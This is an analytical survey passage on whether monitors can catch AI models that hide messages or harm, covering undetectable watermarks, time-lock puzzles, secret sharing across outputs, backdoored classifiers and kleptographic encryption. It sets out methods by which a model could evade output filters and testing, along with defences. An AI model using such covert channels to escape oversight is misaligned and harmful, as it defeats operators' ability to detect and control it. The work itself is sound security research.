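This robustness requires stronger assumptions. The 2023 watermark requires only one-way functions. Christ and Gunn assume either that learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers whose running time is exponential in $\sqrt n$, or that both it and a second problem, planted XOR, are hard for efficient attackers. Planted XOR is the problem of detecting a hidden sparse check in an otherwise random table. Its hardness depends on the parameters. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published result made it easy at the settings in an earlier draft, and Christ and Gunn changed them. More familiar cryptography may not be able to replace these assumptions. *Black-Box Crypto is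 Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) shows that tools such as one-way functions and public-key encryption cannot produce a code of this kind when used only through their inputs and outputs.

### From a mark to a message

A watermark conveys only that a text came from a certain program, but the same mathematics can hide longer messages. In 2024 Or Zamir showed how to hide a message in a model's text so that a receiver with the key can read it without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities, as Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) recount in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. Christ and Gunn extended this to text that someone has partly altered. In their scheme, the message's length is a fixed fraction of the text's length, provided the text has enough entropy.

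Lin and colleagues use this capacity to prevent forgery. An ordinary watermark does not stop someone from studying marked answers and producing a different text that the detector accepts, perhaps to blame the developer for it. In their scheme, the program writes in blocks, and each block secretly carries a digital signature of the one before. The signature covers a digest that lets a verifier check whether a block is close to the signed original, so the signature stays valid if a few words change. The verifier can also recover the original wording. This is the first undetectable watermark to combine robustness to word substitutions with protection against forgery. The version with a secret detection key relies on a variant of learning parity with noise and on standard hash functions and signatures.

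### What the attacks of December 2025 broke

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the security of codes with sparse parity checks at realistic sizes in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. They studied Christ and Gunn's text watermark and a related one for images, and at every setting they considered, they found attacks that needed fewer operations than the claimed security level. The fastest detected a watermark in about $2^{22}$ (four million) operations.

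Their first attack recovers some of the secret parity checks from the public embedding key. Instead of trying every group of positions, it lists half-groups and looks for pairs that cancel out. The researchers tested it on text from a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters and on images from Stable Diffusion:

| Output | Positions per check | Keys for which the attack found checks | Watermarked outputs flagged | Ordinary outputs flagged |
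|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Text | 4 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Images | 4 | 78.9% | 66% | 4% |

A second attack exploits a flaw in how both schemes generate keys. The procedure often gives the table $G$ two identical rows, so the two corresponding output bits agree more often than they would by chance. With three positions per check, nearly every key had this defect. With four, 63% of the text keys and 2.3% of the image keys had it. Wang and colleagues also provide a revised procedure that makes such keys very unlikely.

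The third attack is harder to avoid. It reveals which bits of a codeword were flipped, which an attacker can use to remove the watermark. For text codes of up to $2^{17}$ bits, it takes at most about $2^{75}$ operations. Meeting the usual security target of $2^{128}$ operations would require codes longer than $2^{24}$ bits. At the 18 bits per token used in the DeepSeek experiment, a code that long would need a single answer of more than 900,000 tokens.

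The text watermark also had the more basic problem that, as built, it put no usable signal into ordinary prose. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied a model's choices are. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, even the key holder could not detect the watermark. At 1.4, the key holder detected it in 60% of answers, but the text had begun to mix languages. The attacks on text in the table used a temperature of 1.8, at which the output was close to unreadable.

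These attacks start from the public embedding key, which a secret sender would have no reason to publish. However, an observer doesn't need the key at the smallest group size, three positions. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that someone with enough watermarked images could test every group of three. The image scheme's 16,384 positions form about $7\times10^{11}$ groups of three, which is feasible to test, but about $2^{86}$ groups of seven, which is too many.

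Attacks have broken the proposed image settings with three positions per check and the original key-generation procedure, and both schemes are less secure than claimed. The hardness assumptions for learning parity with noise and planted XOR remain unbroken, and Wang and colleagues' attacks do not contradict the asymptotic theorems. In August 2026, *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* still cited the hardness of learning parity with noise as a basis for pseudorandom codes.

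### A code without sparse checks

The second December paper, by Christ, Golowich and colleagues, is an attempt to remove an underlying weakness of all earlier pseudorandom codes. Each of those codes hid a pattern involving only about $\log n$ positions, because noise would destroy a larger one. An observer could therefore always search for the pattern in about $n^{\log n}$ steps.

The construction starts from a well-known code with an efficient decoder, such as the Reed–Solomon code, in which every parity check involves many positions. The key holder secretly shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position with a separate secret substitution, and adds random errors. To decode, the key holder reverses the substitutions and the shuffle, then runs the ordinary decoder. The permuted codes conjecture is that the resulting codewords look random to every efficient observer, even one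 that sees polynomially many of them.

The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but limited. The conjecture follows from an earlier one that cryptographers proposed for private database searches. For codes with a small alphabet, a number of codewords proportional to $\log n$ is statistically almost the same as random strings, so even an observer with unlimited time learns practically nothing from so few. The method needs all three disguises, because removing any one makes it insecure for some codes. But Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, call the conjecture a non-standard assumption, and cryptographers have studied it far less than learning parity with noise.

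If the conjecture holds, the watermark survives insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, even when the person editing the text knows the detection key. But the amount of editing it provably survives is small, and shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token.

### How much room does ordinary text leave?

Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to Christ, Golowich and colleagues. Earlier robust watermarks generally needed entropy per token that grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for the DeepSeek model. Mazor and colleagues reduced the requirement to one bit of entropy in a fixed fraction of the tokens, regardless of vocabulary size.

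Their method applies the two-draw scheme, which hides one bit, to single tokens. A secret function labels every token 0 or 1, and the program draws two tokens and outputs one whose label matches the next bit of the codeword, if either does. When the choice of token has at least one bit of entropy, the two draws differ at least half the time, so the token carries the right bit with probability at least $5/8$, the same rate as for two equally likely sentences.

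This settles the theoretical question for random substitutions, if learning parity with noise is as hard as Christ and Gunn assumed. It does not make the sparse-check codes work at practical sizes. If $5/8$ of the bits are right, a check on three positions holds 50.8% of the time. A check on 14 positions holds with probability only $2^{-29}$ above one half, so the key holder would have to count about $2^{58}$ checks to detect the difference. With ordinary text, the designer therefore has reason to use checks on few positions, which are the ones an observer can find.

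### What a monitor cannot find

The robust schemes fail at practical sizes, but this gives a monitor little protection because a secret sender may not need robustness. If the text reaches the receiver unaltered, the 2023 construction is enough, and none of the December attacks applies to it. When the text is long enough, this construction can put a signal into a model's output that no efficient reader without the key can find. A better classifier or a larger monitoring model that reads only the text would not change this.

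The result depends on who controls the random numbers. In these schemes, the model computes the probabilities as usual, and the program around it uses random numbers to choose the tokens. If the operator runs that program with trustworthy random numbers, no one can insert this kind of watermark. A model acting alone would have to put the signal into the probabilities, which the operator can record.

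The hidden signal also does not by itself make the text harmful. An efficient reader without the key cannot tell a watermarked recipe from one the original model wrote, and the watermarked recipe is no more dangerous to follow.

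## When can the harm be hidden, and not only a message?

A short calculation shows why a watermarked recipe is no more dangerous to follow than an unmarked one. Suppose an efficient program tests outputs for harm, flagging harmful ones with probability $p$ and benign ones with probability $q$. This test is itself a monitor, with advantage $|p-q|$. If harmful and benign outputs are computationally indistinguishable, every efficient monitor has negligible advantage, so $p$ and $q$ must be almost equal and the test is useless. So if a program can detect the harm from the output in reasonable time, nobody can hide that harm from every monitor.

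Even a weak test can rule out indistinguishability. One that flags 30% of harmful outputs and 20% of benign ones has an advantage of 0.1, which is not negligible. Hidden harm must therefore match benign output on every clue that an efficient program can compute, however loosely the clue is related to harm. If such a program rates harm from 0 to 1, its average ratings of the two sources can differ only negligibly. Otherwise, a monitor could distinguish them by picking a threshold at random and flagging every output that scored above it.

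*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn et al., 2024), a survey of watermarking, makes the same point about the quality of a model's output. If an undetectable watermark made the output worse by any efficiently computable measure, that measure would reveal the watermark. This also applies to defects that show up only across many outputs. A watermark that made an image model draw only excellent pictures of dogs would pass any check of a single picture, but a program that examined twenty pictures would detect the problem. Similarly, a program could compare many decisions by a lending assistant and find that it turned down one group of applicants too often.

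The calculation compares harmful outputs with benign ones, because comparing whole systems can mislead. Suppose one system does obvious harm once in a million answers and another never does. A perfect monitor would catch every harmful answer, yet its advantage in telling the two systems apart from a single answer would be only one in a million. The harm is hard to find in tests because it is rare, not because the harmful answers look benign.

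An efficient test may also exist without anyone having found it. The harm then gets through for now, but only because the monitor is weak. To stay hidden from every efficient monitor, the harm must depend on something the monitor lacks, such as a key, more computing time, facts about the world, or other outputs that complete the one it is reading.

### A key held by the recipient

When a model hides an instruction in ordinary text, an efficient program with the key can extract the instruction and judge it, but no efficient program without the key can tell the text from text that hides nothing. For every key, there is a program with that key written into it that would work as a monitor. The definition of indistinguishability excludes such a program because it fixes the monitor before the key is drawn at random. A monitor that later obtained the key could go back and read all the hidden instructions.

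*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) draws a more sweeping conclusion from this kind of case, that a filter's only consistent policies are to allow everything or to allow nothing. It assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original if the recipient can decode it, that the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which decodings the user has. Suppose the rules permit the answer "yes" and forbid "no", and a user has decided to read each word as the other. A "yes" then conveys forbidden content, so the filter must block it too. Any permitted text could encode a forbidden one in this way.

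This proof needs no hardness assumption, but its conclusion is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof allows any decoding, even one that turns a two-line weather report into a long recipe. Such a decoding would already have to contain the recipe, so the user would learn nothing from the model. The model contributes something only when the decoding key is much shorter than the text it unlocks, and hiding that text from a monitor then depends on cryptographic assumptions again. The premise also treats a text as forbidden whenever some user might be able to decode it, although for most texts no such user exists.

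### More computing time

Some outputs have effects that appear only when a computer runs them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malicious. Glukhov and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no filter can reliably judge the programs a model writes. They acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a filter can still approve the programs it is able to check and reject all others. If it can check most of the useful programs, it will reject few of them.

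Time-lock puzzles offer more precise control, because their maker decides in advance how much work a solution will take. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Ball's co-author Greg Gluch taught at MIT, describe such a puzzle as a way of sending a message to the future. The maker multiplies two large secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a random number $r$, and publishes $n$ and $r$. The solution is

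$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

which is what remains after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. The maker can use $s$ as a key to encrypt a message.

Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, with $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, a solver without the primes has to square ten times modulo 77 to get 16. The maker computes that $2^{10}=1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, so the answer is $2^4=16$. With a realistic 2,048-bit $n$ and a trillion squarings, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, while a solver doing a million squarings a second would need eleven and a half days.

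Extra processors hardly help, since each squaring uses the result of the previous one. This is a conjecture, although decades of experience support it. The puzzle also depends on $n$ being hard to factor. The factoring records of 2026 are therefore a reason to use a long $n$, and a large quantum computer would break the puzzle.

A time-lock puzzle, unlike a key, doesn't require the sender and recipient to agree on a secret beforehand. The recipient only needs to spend more time than the monitor did. The protection is temporary, because a monitor with as much time as the recipient could open the puzzle too.

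### Facts about the world

Harm can also be hidden without cryptography. In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI controller reads a sensor that shows which of two tanks is full and which is empty. A safe controller pumps liquid into the empty tank, and a malicious one pumps it into the full tank, which overflows. If each tank is equally likely to be the full one, both controllers send the command "fill tank A" half the time. A monitor that reads only the commands therefore has an advantage of exactly zero in telling the controllers apart, even with unlimited computing time. But it lacks only a single bit of information, and a monitor that can also read the sensor will catch every harmful command.

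Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give a more realistic example in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. An AI system writes a complex business plan that subtly recommends cutting costs by excluding clients with certain characteristics. To judge the harm, a monitor would need to know who those clients are and what happens to them when they lose the service. The example shows that harm can be hard to assess from the text alone, but not that the task is computationally hard, since nobody has proved that a monitor with the same data as the system that wrote the plan would still fail.

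### Other outputs that complete this one

Harm can also be spread over several outputs. The simplest method is the one-time pad. If the secret is 1011, four coin tosses might give the random string 0110. A second string has a 0 wherever the secret and the random string agree and a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Comparing 0110 and 1101 in the same way recovers 1011.

Each string alone is uniformly random. The first consists of coin tosses. In the second, each toss keeps or flips one bit of the secret with equal probability, so all 16 results are equally likely whatever the secret is. Seeing only one of the strings therefore gives a monitor no information about the secret, no matter how long it computes. A random string would look odd in a letter, but a sender could embed each string in ordinary text with the methods for hiding messages.

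Reading in batches does not help a monitor if the outputs are independent draws. These two strings are not independent, so a monitor that compared them would recover the secret. In practice, the hard part is finding which outputs belong together. A million stored outputs form about 500 billion pairs, which a program could check. If the sender splits the secret into five parts, there are about $8\times10^{27}$ groups of five, which is too many to check. The recipient already knows which outputs to combine. An operator can narrow the search by grouping outputs by user.

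Glukhov and colleagues describe a less exact version, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user asks for several pieces of a malicious program in separate conversations. Each piece is a function that many legitimate programs contain, so its content gives no reason for a filter to block it. The pieces need no encryption because they are harmless on their own, but the user must know how to assemble them. The model contributes less to the harm when the user supplies more of the design.

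### The output-filter theorem

Ball and colleagues use time-lock puzzles to construct a case in which harmful and benign outputs are provably indistinguishable under their assumptions. The filter reads both the prompt and the answer. Neither the filter nor the model can query the harm measure, $H$, while the system is in use, but they may have seen examples of harmful and benign answers during training, or an approximate description of $H$.

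Let $\lambda$ be the security parameter. The theorem starts with any efficient model $M$ whose answers are varied enough, any prompt $x$ and any harm measure $H$. For these, Ball and colleagues construct a second model $M'$, which is also efficient, and a second harm measure $H'$, such that:

- $H'$ rates nearly all answers from $M'$ as harmful.
- $H'$ and $H$ give the same rating to nearly all of $M$'s ordinary answers to $x$.
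- No filter that runs for at most $2^{\varepsilon\lambda}$ steps has more than a negligible advantage in telling the answers of $M'$ from $M$'s answers to $x$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1 whose value the theorem leaves open.

The theorem would be trivial if $H'$ did not have to agree with $H$ on ordinary answers, because $H'$ could then count every answer as harmful.

The answers must be varied because $M'$ has to fit a puzzle into them. Ball and colleagues state this condition in terms of Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is on average. But the proof needs nearly every answer to be unpredictable. A high average doesn't guarantee this, because a few very long random answers can raise it even if almost none of the others has room for a puzzle.

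In practice, an answer must be long enough to hold the puzzle. With a 2,048-bit $n$, the puzzle consists of a scrambled form of $n$ and a number $r$ of about the same length, which together take up roughly 4,000 bits, and the hidden message and some auxiliary data add more. Estimates of the entropy of ordinary prose range from about one bit per word to about one bit per letter, so a single answer would need at least 4,000 letters, or roughly 800 words, and perhaps several times that. If a filter cut answers off after 500 words, they would be too short for this construction, although a sender might spread a puzzle over several answers.

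The theorem also assumes more about time-lock puzzles than cryptographers usually do. The definition that Ball and colleagues adopt covers puzzles whose difficulty $t$ is polynomial in $\lambda$. For output filters, they set an exponential difficulty, $t=2^\lambda$, and assume that repeated squaring remains secure at that level. They prove the result only for the repeated-squaring puzzle, adapting the proof of a companion theorem about prompts. Newer puzzles based on lattice problems might withstand quantum computers, but it is not known whether the companion theorem extends to them.

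### Why a stronger filter fails as well

Here, a filter can have more computing power than the model and still be unable to judge what the model writes, because making a puzzle takes far less computation than solving one. With $\lambda=200$, the maker needs about 200 squarings to reduce the exponent, plus a number of multiplications that depends on the length of $n$. Solving the puzzle takes $2^{200}$ squarings, or about $10^{60}$. A filter could run a billion times longer than $M'$ and make no noticeable progress. The relevant comparison is between the filter's time and that of the environment, meaning whatever receives the answer and turns it into harm.

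Training the filter on examples doesn't help either. $M'$ uses no long-term secret, so the filter's developers could study its entire program and use it to generate a million harmful answers. But each answer contains a puzzle with new primes. A classifier that learned to recognise such answers could efficiently tell puzzles from random strings, which the security assumption rules out.

The same arithmetic creates a problem for the theorem. If the environment has to perform $10^{60}$ squarings before the harm occurs, the harm will never occur. At a billion squarings a second, this would take about $10^{51}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds old. Ball and colleagues point out that the puzzle can be easier, but the theorem's guarantee then holds only against filters that run for fewer than $t^\varepsilon$ steps.

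An easier puzzle makes the threat more believable. Suppose the recipient can wait a month, the filter must decide within ten seconds, and both can do a million squarings a second. The recipient can then complete about 2.6 trillion squarings and the filter ten million. With $t$ set to 2.6 trillion, the bound $t^\varepsilon$ covers the filter's ten million squarings if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.57. If repeated squaring has no shortcut, $\varepsilon$ can be close to 1.

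An auditor could also open a puzzle with a month of computing, but would not know which answers contained one. Checking a million answers would take a million machine-months, whereas a recipient who knows which answer to open needs only one machine-month. An operator could check a random sample, and would probably catch a model that used such puzzles regularly.

### The proof as a chain of distributions

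The proof compares three sources of answers. Source A is the original model $M$ answering $x$. Source B uses the same probabilities but chooses words so that someone who has the model can later work out from the answer which random bits it used. Source C, which is $M'$, is the same as B except that a puzzle and an encrypted message replace the random bits.

The distributions A and B differ only through rounding. Greater numerical precision makes this difference as small as desired, so even an observer with unlimited time could not use it to tell them apart.

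B and C are different distributions, but no filter within the time bound can tell them apart. A filter that did could be used to tell strings that contain a puzzle from truly random ones, which would break the underlying cryptography. The proof that Alice can hide a bit from the warden also works by showing that a successful filter could be used to break the cryptography.

A filter's advantage in distinguishing A from C is at most the sum of its advantages in distinguishing A from B and B from C. Both are negligible, so their sum is too. Marinov and Fitzgerald use the same argument for the companion theorem about prompts.

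The measure $H'$ rates an answer by how harmful its hidden message is. To find the message, it recovers the random bits from the answer, solves the puzzle if there is one, and decrypts the result. In ordinary answers, the recovered bits are random. The proof requires harmful messages to be rare among strings of their length, so random bits almost never decode to one. $H'$ then uses the rating from $H$ instead.

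### A harm measure made for the proof

The calculation with $p$ and $q$ shows the theorem's main weakness. Suppose an efficient program could compute the original harm measure $H$. The answers of $M'$ would then score almost exactly the same under $H$ as those of $M$, because the two are indistinguishable. If $M$'s answers to $x$ were harmless, those of $M'$ would be too. All the additional harm in the theorem comes from replacing $H$ with $H'$.

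*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) raises a version of this objection. It defines an AI system as complete if its answers are both helpful and harmless when no adversary interferes. Villa and colleagues argue that $M'$ and $H'$ "talk through" a covert channel, because $M'$ puts a secret message into the answer and $H'$ classifies the answer as harmful when it detects one. They say this contradicts completeness, and add that the channel requires a problem that is hard for the filter but not for the harm measure.

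Ball and colleagues would accept the last point, since they say that the harm measure may take far longer to compute than the filter can run. The point about completeness comes from different starting assumptions. Villa and colleagues prove that a model and a filter can be combined safely if each already does its own job, so their result presupposes a filter that recognises the harm in question. Ball and colleagues describe harm that no efficient filter could recognise. Villa and colleagues themselves allow that a good filter may have to be about as complex as the model. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that we still need a reason to think real harm could behave like $H'$.

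For an operator, harm depends on real-world effects, which can't be chosen to fit the model. Something in the world would have to do what $H'$ does in the proof. It would need the prompt and a copy of the model to recover the random bits, and would then have to solve the puzzle and act on the message. Others might notice any of these steps. A human accomplice could carry them out, but one who had shared a key with the model would have an easier method, which hides the message from every efficient monitor and needs only one-way functions. The time-lock version also covers the case where the model and the recipient never agreed on a secret, a difference that Ball and colleagues emphasise when they compare their work with that of Glukhov and colleagues. Even then, the recipient must know to look for a message.

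Nature could play the part of $H'$ without an accomplice only if the model had an efficient way of knowing which proposals are harmful when the filter can't work it out. Many real consequences are hard to predict. A chemist may be unable to say which of a thousand proposed compounds will turn out to be toxic, and a filter may do no better. But if the model can't predict it either, harmful proposals occur at whatever rate chance produces, and nobody has hidden anything. In the proof, the two primes let the model produce harmful proposals on purpose. Nobody has shown that chemistry or economics offers a comparable shortcut, one that lets a designer aim for a harmful result that no efficient examiner can foresee.

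### Do contrived weaknesses become real?

The output-filter theorem proves that for every model there exists some replacement that no efficient filter can police, given a suitable harm measure. It does not show that the models people use are like this. Marinov and Fitzgerald include this warning in their notes on the companion theorem, where they call the malicious model a newly built wrapper around the original. The output-filter theorem has the same logical form and also replaces the harm measure.

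Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports on the prompt theorem and concludes that the results should always hold for any system that relies on filters, including future ones. This is right if it means that every filter of the relevant kind fails on some possible model, but not if it means that every model has answers that defeat every filter. The theorem has no bearing on an operator's particular model unless there is reason to suspect that its developers, or its training, produced something like $M'$.

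Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, but they argue that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs running on the Ethereum blockchain. The thief exploited re-entrancy, a flaw that lets someone call a program again before it has finished updating its records. Ball and colleagues say people had regarded this flaw as a theoretical edge case.

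The precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is little evidence of how likely such an attack is, because people forget the contrived flaws that never led to disasters. The Ethereum flaw was also already in programs that held real money, so an attacker only had to find it. For a time-lock attack on an output filter, someone would have to build both the model that makes the puzzles and the recipient that solves them.

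In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters on a range of current language models, using adversarial prompts, many of them about cybersecurity. Each filter could query the model only a limited number of times. As this limit increased, the share of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter. Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a "harm floor" that filters with limited resources may be unable to remove.

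The way Dutt and colleagues labelled outputs undermines this interpretation. They counted an output as harmful if it failed a keyword-based check. This check is an efficient test for harm, so the harmful outputs in the experiment were easy to distinguish from the benign ones. A filter that ran the same check and refused whenever an output failed would have reduced the measured rate to zero. The plateau therefore reflects how these particular filters worked and is not evidence of computational hardness.

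### What the theorem implies for a guardrail AI

Ball and colleagues apply their result to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. As they describe it, this system would explain the world through Bayesian inference, updating probabilities as evidence comes in, and would pursue no goals of its own. One use would be to monitor AI systems that do pursue goals. In another arrangement, one Scientist AI would suggest experiments and a more powerful one would assess whether they were safe.

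Ball and colleagues object that even the more powerful system might miss dangerous suggestions. They also ask why a second system is needed if the one making the suggestions is as trustworthy as its designers hope. They infer that safety sometimes requires agency, because it may be impossible to judge how harmful some actions are without carrying them out.

The first objection is correct that no guardrail that reads only outputs could catch a model like $M'$. But $M'$ hides its puzzles deliberately, which a system without goals would have no motive to do. As for the question about the second system, trust can be partial. If designers are 95% sure that the first system is safe, a second check is still worth having for the other 5%, because it can catch every kind of harm that a program can recognise.

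A guardrail that estimates probabilities could also be useful when it cannot tell harmful outputs from benign ones. It would give every output the same probability of harm, equal to the overall share of harmful outputs, which it would have to estimate from other evidence. If that estimate were ten in a million, the operator might accept the risk for a chatbot but have grounds to switch off a system that controls a power station.

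The inference about agency does not follow from the proof, because there a very long calculation determines whether an answer is harmful, and a computer with enough time could do it without acting. The filter doesn't have enough time, and goals or the ability to act would not give it more.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that outside auditors, such as a government body, should have access to a model's internals, including its weights (the numbers learned in training). A monitor with access to the whole system would have a much easier task, because $M'$ has the hidden message in readable form before encrypting it. But there might be nothing to find in the weights, because $M'$ uses the same probabilities as $M$ and hides the message in the random numbers that select each token. As with undetectable watermarks, an operator could defeat this construction by supplying trustworthy random numbers.

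## Can monitoring a system in use catch what testing it beforehand cannot?

A system may behave exactly as its developers intend until it receives a trigger, a rare input that only an attacker knows. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 128 random bits. A tester who tries $2^{60}$ different strings, which takes about 36 years at a billion a second, finds it with probability

$$\frac{2^{60}}{2^{128}}=2^{-68}$$

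or about one in $3\times10^{20}$. Testing works much better against a less random trigger. If the attacker had picked it from a list of a million common phrases, the tester could simply try them all.

Someone monitoring a system in use doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker has to send it. But they still have to notice that something is wrong, which depends on having something to compare the output with.

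### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a program's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make the classifier approve any application by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

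One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company's program treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it runs the original classifier. Any input on which this program and the original classifier differ must contain a valid signature, so finding one without the secret key means forging a signature. If one-way functions exist, no efficient tester can do this, even with the program's full code.

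An observer with the code can catch more once the program is in use than by testing it beforehand. The signature check must be in the program, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, so the observer can run the check on each application as it arrives and flag every altered one.

Their other main construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner who has the whole program and its training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training doesn't change. The company replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems on arbitrary lattices, whereas the lattice attacks of 2026 are on structured lattices.

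To trigger this backdoor, the company adds the same secret key to any application. If a customer is refused and then applies again with the altered figures, the bank can subtract one application from the other to get the key. Two records from the system in use would then reveal a backdoor that no efficient examination of the program could find. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness because seeing altered applications doesn't help anyone create new ones, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

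The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the company's alterations. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations, and too much noise makes the classifier useless for honest customers.

### Programs that leak the user's key

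Cryptographers studying subverted encryption software have compared testing and observation more exactly. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) consider an intelligence agency that replaces the encryption program in a product with its own version. The recipient can still decrypt the messages with ordinary software. But the replacement contains a second key, and anyone who has that key can work out the user's key from the encrypted messages.

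They define detection through a game like the warden's, in which a tester chooses messages and must work out whether the genuine program or the replacement encrypted them. The tester may know the users' keys but not the agency's.

Many encryption methods start each encrypted message with a random string, so that the same message looks different each time. One attack replaces this string. Suppose the string and the user's key are both 128 bits long. The replacement program picks a random position in the key and combines the bit at that position with the position's seven-bit number and 120 random bits. It then encrypts the result under the agency's key and uses it as the opening string. Each message gives the agency one bit of the user's key, and after about 700 messages, on average, the agency has the whole key. Unless a tester can break the cipher, a million messages give the tester an advantage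 of at most $2^{-80}$ in telling the replacement program from the original.

A more general attack uses the same idea as Alice's scheme for hiding a bit. The replacement makes its random choices so that a pseudorandom function, applied to the encrypted message under the agency's key, gives the next bit of the user's key. Leaking a 128-bit key therefore takes 128 messages. Unlike Alice, the replacement can keep drawing until the bit is right, because the proof assumes that each random choice gives a different encrypted message and that all of these are equally likely. Even if the encryption method uses only seven random bits per message, the resulting bias adds at most $2^{-128}$ per message to a tester's advantage.

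Watching the program in use doesn't help against either attack. The tester in the game already has the messages, their encrypted versions and the user's key, and an observer of real traffic would see nothing more.

Bellare and colleagues call this problem the danger of choice. A standard can require a random string, but nobody can tell by looking at one string whether a program chose it at random. Their solution is an encryption scheme with unique ciphertexts, meaning that the recipient's software accepts only one encrypted version for any key, message and position in the conversation. The sender's software keeps track of the position, so repeated messages can still look different. If everything the replacement program sends decrypts correctly, it must send exactly what the genuine program would have sent, so the agency learns nothing extra.

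Even if the genuine program is deterministic and so produces only one encrypted version of a message, the recipient's software might accept several. A replacement program could then leak information by choosing among them.

### A leak that waits for a secret input

The guarantee for unique ciphertexts requires every message to decrypt correctly. In 2015 Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering showed that allowing even a tiny chance of decryption failure removes the protection. Their replacement program works exactly like the genuine one unless the message equals a secret 128-bit trigger, in which case it attaches the user's key to the encrypted message.

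A tester who tries $q$ messages has an advantage of at most $q\cdot2^{-128}$, even with unlimited computing time. For $2^{60}$ messages, this bound is $2^{-68}$, the same as in the opening example. The attack works on any encryption scheme in practical use, whether or not the scheme makes random choices. The trigger could also be a username or network address, which an agency that wants to intercept someone's messages might be able to influence.

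Since no one-time test could reliably find such a trigger, Degabriele and his co-authors instead gave the detector the user's key and a record of the messages that the program actually encrypted, along with the results. A scheme resists subversion if a single detector can recognise any replacement at least as well as the agency can exploit it.

Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this definition because the detector can compare each encrypted message with the only correct one. If the replacement ever sends something different, the detector flags it; otherwise, the agency sees only what the genuine program would have sent. The comparison doesn't depend on what the trigger is or whether one exists. The detector can also check each message before the program sends it, and so stop the one that contains the user's key.

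### Offline and online watchdogs

*Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) develops a general framework for such attacks. It includes a trusted tester, called a watchdog, that has the program's specification. An offline watchdog examines the program once, before use, by trying inputs and comparing the results with the specification. An online watchdog also sees the record of actual use. Chow, Russell and colleagues (2019) prefer the offline kind in *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* because an online watchdog has to run alongside the program and collect all its communication.

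An offline watchdog is enough if it can draw test inputs from the same distribution as real ones and the specification allows only one output for each input. If a program is wrong on one in a thousand of these inputs, 5,000 tests will expose it more than 99% of the time.

Testing a program beforehand fails if the attacker can choose an input after the test. Russell, Tang and colleagues give a minimal example in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*. The program is supposed to return its input unchanged, but the subverted version returns a string of zeros for one secret input. An offline watchdog, which tests the program before use, has almost no chance of finding that input, while an online watchdog, which monitors the program in use, only has to compare the output with the input. Chow and colleagues describe a similar attack on programs that check digital signatures,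 where the subverted program accepts a signature as valid whenever it receives a certain secret string.

Another example from Russell and colleagues defeats both kinds of watchdog. The specification requires a random string. The subverted program uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key to label every string 0 or 1, and returns only strings labelled 0. Someone with the key can soon recognise the program, because a genuine one would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of returning ten such strings in a row. Without the key, no efficient watchdog can detect that half the strings are missing, and each string the program returns is an acceptable output.

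| How the subverted program differs from the genuine one | Offline watchdog | Online watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| One output is correct, and the program is wrong on a noticeable share of ordinary inputs | Catches it | Catches it |
| One output is correct, and the program is wrong only on a secret trigger | Almost always misses it | Catches it when the attacker uses the trigger |
| Many outputs are allowed, and the program uses a secret key to choose among them | Misses it | Misses it |

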